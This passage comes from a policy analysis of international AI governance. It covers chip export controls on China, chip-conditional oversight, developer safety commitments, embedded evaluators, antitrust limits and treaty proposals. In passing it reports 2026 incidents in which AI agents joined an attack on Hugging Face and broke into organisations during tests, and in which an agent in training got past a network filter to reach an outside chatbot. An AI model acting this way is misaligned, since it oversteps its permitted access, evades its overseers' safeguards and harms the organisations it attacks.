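Chinese developers are short of computing power. The 3.4 million chips requested in six months are about twice as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected rationing, but they have also rented chips abroad, which suggests the shortage is real.

It's harder to show that the controls caused China's lag in AI capability, which Epoch AI put at seven months on average. The controls began in October 2022, but that average only covers models since 2023, so it can't be compared with the lag before the controls. American developers also had more money to spend. Controls may have kept Chinese developers from catching up, or the lag may have been similar without them.

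Huawei's growth is the main evidence that the effect could fade. The company shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman. Even if each chip matched an H100, together they would provide only about a third of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But Huawei could close much of that gap if its output kept growing this fast.

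The article blames American controls for this growth. It compares them with the strict export rules that Congress imposed on satellites in 1998, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts. The comparison is partly apt, since a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it might not otherwise win. But China adopted a policy in 2014 of building its own chip industry, well before these controls. Huawei's suppliers also can't buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, whereas European companies already knew how to build satellites.

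Efficient training also weakens the controls. It let DeepSeek and Moonshot build strong models without a huge cluster for the final training run, though more chips would have let them run more experiments and serve more customers. The controls have therefore probably limited how much AI work Chinese companies can do, without stopping them from training models about half a year behind the best.

### Slowing a developer without making it safer

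A delay can improve safety somewhat. If an American model learns to find flaws in widely used software, a six-month lead may be enough time to repair many of them before a Chinese open-weight model can find them too. A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run, even if the weights are free.

But having fewer chips doesn't necessarily make a developer more careful. The developer may cut safety tests to save computing power for training, and in the models of AI races, a developer that is behind sometimes takes greater risks to catch up. The controls also don't limit chip purchases by developers in the United States, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which built the models that broke into outside systems in 2026.

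The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". This stated purpose is narrower than AI safety. By that standard, the controls would fail if China built a military model, even a well-tested one, but they are not meant to prevent careless development of American military models.

### Making chips conditional on safety

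Belfield proposes using access to chips to get developers to accept oversight. A government would let a company accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if the company gave notice of the run, assessed its risks and allowed independent tests. Officials could also audit data centres, for example by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

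Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement between countries, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, security features in the chips.

The US government already attaches detailed conditions to H200 licences, and the Chip Security Act would help officials find chips after delivery. Adding a safety framework, independent tests and incident reports to the licence conditions would, in principle, be a fairly small change.

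The seller's leverage falls once the chips arrive. Officials could withhold future deliveries and support, but the developer would keep the chips it already had. Location tracking wouldn't help much, because it shows where a chip is but not what model it is training.

The buyer can also refuse a deal that comes with safety conditions. The Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20 after the US government approved its sale, and would probably object more strongly to chips that send reports to American auditors. Huawei's chips make refusal easier, even if they are slower. Safety conditions work best while the buyer has no good alternative, and China may not lack one for long.

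Chinese developers would also have reason to doubt that the United States would keep its side of the bargain. The US government has used chip licences to seek military advantage, revenue and trade concessions, so a company that passed every safety test might still lose its supply of chips in the next dispute. Export controls don't cover sales within the United States, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before officials could impose the same condition on OpenAI or Anthropic. Without such a law, the US government would be requiring foreign developers to undergo safety tests that are voluntary for American ones.

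The approach also assumes that dangerous models need very large clusters. Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing required or developers could spread training across many small sites. Licensing only clusters of 32,000 chips would miss a model like Kimi K2.5, while licensing clusters of 1,900 would burden many companies with no plans to build a frontier model.

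## Agreements among developers and among governments

A national law has little force outside the country's own market, and developers that obey it may fall behind foreign rivals. An agreement could address both problems, because each party would accept limits only if the others did too. Developers have made several promises of this kind since 2024, while governments have mostly agreed to continue discussions.

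### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more, including Nvidia and MiniMax, joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to stop work on any model whose risks it could not keep within the framework's limits.

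The evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, including all the leading American developers, although xAI's was only a draft. Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute were among the companies without one.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but the promise to stop is much harder to check because each company chooses its own limit, judges whether a model has reached it and can rewrite the framework. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

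The change is understandable, because if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is when the race models generally predict the most corner-cutting. The condition may also seldom be met, since no lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index after GPT-4's had lasted much longer than three months.

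### The pauses of 2026

Developers each paused some work in 2026 after their own accidents. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

In August OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause on training and running its most capable models with tools, and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

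A frontier developer can therefore stop for safety reasons even if no law requires it. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and the companies kept competing. By mid-November, OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two highest-scoring models in the world.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. By early December, no developers had announced an agreement on pace.

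### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this was too late to catch the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators also need to see a company's monitoring and procedures, because a model's risk depends partly on how well its developer monitors it.

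Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-level access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Other evaluators get less access. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

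OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilot projects, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

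The largest team at OpenAI whose terms are public is Apollo Research's, so it makes the fairest comparison with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
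| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team as colleagues | Freely with approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | It can dispute them publicly | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |

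OpenAI has only partly kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

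OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared it was backing away from the promise. One of them had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

Anthropic has come much closer to what it promised. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who work for an agency that can punish the bank. Anthropic chose METR, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

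### What competitors may agree

Amodei's first step needs no agreement between rivals, which may be why it happened first. Coordinating the pace of development is legally riskier because the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about competitors who agree to limit output.

Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it claimed, low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI developers would have a more sympathetic motive than the carmakers, but an agreement to delay better models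 would still restrict competition on quality.

Narrow cooperation among developers, such as a common safety test, carries much less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown, because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. Each developer can also slow down independently. To slow down together, developers would want an antitrust exemption from Congress or, more simply, a law that imposed the same limit on all of them.

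### Summits and the United Nations

Governments have met regularly on AI since November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on its risks at Bletchley Park in Britain. At a later meeting in Seoul, governments planned to identify the levels at which a model's risks would become severe. Belfield saw this as the start of common safety standards and compared it with the early work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

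The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no agreed risk levels, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The New Delhi summit a year later was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. Belfield had suggested a permanent secretariat to follow up between summits on the promises made at them. Without one, each host sets its own priorities and can easily leave earlier promises off the agenda.

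The United Nations offers more continuity. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI and an annual dialogue open to every member state. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could give governments a common account of the dangers, but it cannot inspect companies, and its mandate excludes military AI. The US government opposed the panel's appointment. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

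### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the strongest developers, have made some progress between themselves. In September 2026 their teams discussed AI during trade talks, and at a summit in Washington a few days later they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

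On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the US-China AI dialogue, under which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be the first part of the dialogue to concern how companies build models.

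It is unclear whether the November exchange between the US and China took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27. In a Caixin article on November 24, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both articles were written before the planned meeting, and neither government's account of it was widely known by early December. An earlier US-China dialogue on AI met in Geneva in May 2024 and then lapsed.

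Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, a broader and vaguer aim. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

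The incident channel could be useful even if the countries agree on little else. An American official who sees a Chinese model attacking a power grid needs to know quickly whether Beijing ordered the attack or a company lost control of its agents. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. A government also can't warn anyone about an incident that its own companies haven't reported to it.

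Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

### An inspection agency

Belfield's International AI Agency would have three tasks, all borrowed from the IAEA. It would write safety standards, check that developers follow them, and help member states share in the benefits of AI. The last task gives states without frontier developers a reason to join.

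The agency would grow in five stages. National safety institutes would first test new models, then share data and methods with one another. Governments would turn the best methods into common standards at summits. The agency would then check compliance, at first by comparing companies' publications with their promises and with independent testers' findings. Inspectors would visit data centres only in the last stage, to audit the chips and look for signs of tampering.

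This would work only if the states that host frontier developers and very large data centres joined. Belfield expects the agency to supervise only five to ten companies, because few others could afford frontier training. Inspectors would check that a developer had declared each large training run, assessed its risks and protected the model from theft.

To find an undeclared run in a registered data centre, the agency could use Belfield's puzzles for randomly chosen chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. Each random check has a 1 per cent chance of landing on one of them, so 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Unregistered chips are harder to find, and the agency would need sales records, satellite images, electricity data and informers to locate them.

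Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, states that did not join would lose access to advanced chips. Belfield contrasts the agency he proposes with one that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping. Their organisation would certify countries' regulation instead of inspecting individual companies and data centres. This is less intrusive, but it relies on each national regulator to be honest about its own industry, and that honesty is doubtful where the state builds AI itself.

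The IAEA's history supports both sides. Belfield points out that 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined and that most assessments of its work are favourable. But its inspectors visited declared sites in Iraq throughout the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded by writing a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

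The comparison with the IAEA also falls short because the agency mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the two strongest powers. A better precedent for this is the missile treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. Under it, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

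### A treaty that caps training

Other researchers want to pause all frontier training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

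At the speed assumed in the previous section, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. An owner of a cluster that small could therefore do little harm by cheating, and inspectors could concentrate on larger ones. People could keep using existing models, but the cap would forbid training another Kimi K2.5, or even another Apertus, the Swiss universities' model.

A cap on compute alone would weaken as algorithms improved. At the rates of improvement given earlier, a training run of 10^24 operations could within three years match one that would take between 6 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^26 today. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient. That ban would be far harder to verify than the cap, since such research doesn't require a large building.

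The coalition would find hidden projects by tracking chips from the factory onwards, inspecting data centres, using intelligence agencies and protecting whistleblowers. States that refused to join would face a chip embargo and sanctions. If one of them started a dangerous project anyway, members could resort to sabotage or force. The threat of force makes the cap more credible, but mistaken intelligence about a data centre could start a war.

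Some activists want to begin with one country. AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable is urging Congress to halt all frontier AI development, in a campaign based on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The public may be receptive, since 64 per cent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast. An American halt would stop most of the leading developers, but it would also give Chinese developers time to close a gap of about seven months unless China stopped as well.

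### Verification, cheating and the advantage to the leader

Critics of the IAEA comparison say that inspectors could never control software because it is intangible. Belfield replies that training is physical, whatever the nature of the finished model. This is a good answer for frontier training but a poor one for a low cap on training compute, because a run of 10^24 operations needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days, and they would fit in a few rooms.

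Records of existing chips are also incomplete. If inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 20,000 would still be missing. These chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months, though someone would first have to collect them in one place and connect them. Accounting for chips gets harder each year governments wait, because factories keep making more that nobody tracks.

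A state might also sign and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. The convention had no inspectors, so this example mainly supports including verification in an agreement. But a training cap would also raise the reward for cheating, because a state with a secret model would face rivals who had stopped. Supporters can reply that inspectors only need to find a large violation before it produces a model good enough to matter, and that a low cap gives them more time because a cheater starts further from such a model.

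The hardest objection to a cap is that each side fears the other would gain from it. A cap would leave the United States with the best existing models and most of the chips, so China might see it as a way to make second place permanent. American officials fear that China would use the pause to catch up on chips and then leave the agreement. Both fears could be justified. Sharing the benefits of AI might reassure China, and a schedule for gradual cuts might reassure both governments, but neither measure would remove the distrust. A related criticism is that governments do not agree on how dangerous frontier AI is. Belfield replies that joint tests would supply the evidence. The planned exchange of testing methods between the United States and China would be an easy way to start.

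### How many parties an agreement needs

The number depends on what the agreement limits.

| What the agreement covers | Why these states matter | States needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models | Every developer within ten points of the best model in May 2026's table was American or Chinese | The United States and China, and probably Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters |
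| New advanced chips | Few companies can make the chips, their memory and the machines that produce them | The above, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
| Every run above 10^26 operations | A developer could use a very large data centre abroad | The above, with hosts such as the UAE and Malaysia |
| Every run above 10^24 operations | A few hundred chips are enough | Nearly every state with a commercial data centre |

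Governments can start an agreement on frontier models with very few members, provided that both the United States and China join. China would object to Taiwan joining as a state, so the American government might instead bind Taiwanese manufacturers through its rules on chip technology, as it already does for exports.

The conditions for a treaty to take effect also matter. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never entered into force because several of them have refused. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only eleven countries, provided they accounted for two thirds of world consumption. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. An AI treaty could take effect once its members accounted for a set share of the world's advanced chips. A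 high enough share would make United States membership necessary without letting any small state block the treaty.
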